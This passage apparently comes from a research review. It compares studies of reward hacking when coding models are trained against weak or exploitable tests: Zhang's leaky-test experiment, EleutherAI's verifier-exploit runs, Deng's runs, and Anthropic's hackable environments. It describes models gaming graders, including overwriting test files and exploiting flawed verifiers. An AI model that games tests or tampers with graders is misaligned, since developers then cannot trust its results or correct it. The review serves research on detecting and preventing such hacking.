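Rajan's audit of coding tasks left open what happens to a model that trains on weak tests. Zhang tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), fixing the main analysis before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 short Python problems for 400 steps, and repeated this with five random seeds. One copy earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing automatically generated tests, about 105 per problem.

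The copy trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 held-out problems, scored with the larger test suites, it was only 0.20 points behind. The statistical upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. But training raised held-out scores by less than 3 points in either copy, so a loss of 0.75 would still be a sizable part of the gain.

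The weak tests did reward bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and judged 47.6 percent of them to be wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as faults in the extra tests. But the share of false passes did not grow during training. Correct and wrong programs that pass get the same reward, so the reward does not favor the wrong ones. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate hacking.

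Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth, although the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points in one of them. Zhang also cites experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic verifier errors made training stall or collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors. The reassuring result therefore may not hold for every faulty verifier.

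Zhang's most useful finding for developers may be that a check that needs little compute can predict, before training, which problems will produce the most false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards during training. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of the false rewards.

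### Exploits that models were slow to learn

EleutherAI had the opposite problem from Anthropic. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on their coding problems, and the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits. This happened even though the researchers put a clue to the exploit in every problem description, varied the training settings and the mix of exploits, and in some runs let the model try again after feedback. In one run, the gap between the vulnerable and secure verifiers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward.

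In a second experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without that request, the two model families differed widely, with GPT-OSS still exploiting about 25 percent of cases and Qwen less than 5 percent.

Yet the even smaller Qwen3 models in Deng and colleagues' runs did learn to hack, often in more than half of their attempts. The variety of flaws probably explains part of the difference. Deng and colleagues used only two loopholes, so a trick that worked on one problem would likely work on many others. EleutherAI spread 26 types of flaw across about 750 problems, so the model got much less practice with each.

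### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Model | Flaws | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Large frontier model | 80 environments, all known to be hackable | Harmful actions in unrelated simulations |
| Zhang | Three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Too few tests | Correct solutions to new problems |
| EleutherAI | Qwen 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters | 26 types of exploit, with clues | How quickly the model learned to hack |

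These results are compatible. Zhang measured whether models became worse programmers, and a model could keep its coding ability while learning to cheat whenever it has the chance. Zhang's weak tests also gave the models little to learn beyond individual wrong answers, whereas an agent that learns to overwrite a test file can use the same method in any environment that leaves its test files exposed.

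Anthropic's experiment can't show how much harm one missed flaw does, because every environment in it was hackable. By the company's own count, at least 10 percent of its normal training mix was flawed before the freeze, and its public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. But those models also had other safety training, and some of the flagged environments were broken rather than exploitable. EleutherAI's runs show that a model can train for a long time with an exploit available and not learn it, at least if the model is fairly small and the exploits are varied.

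When developers can't fix everything at once, it makes sense to start with exploits that would work in many environments, particularly those that involve tampering with the grader. A few missing tests on a single problem can usually wait. It is still unclear how many exploits that work across environments a training run can tolerate. Developers could test this by training copies of the same capable model on mixes in which 1, 10 or 50 percent of the environments are hackable, then running every copy through the same simulations.
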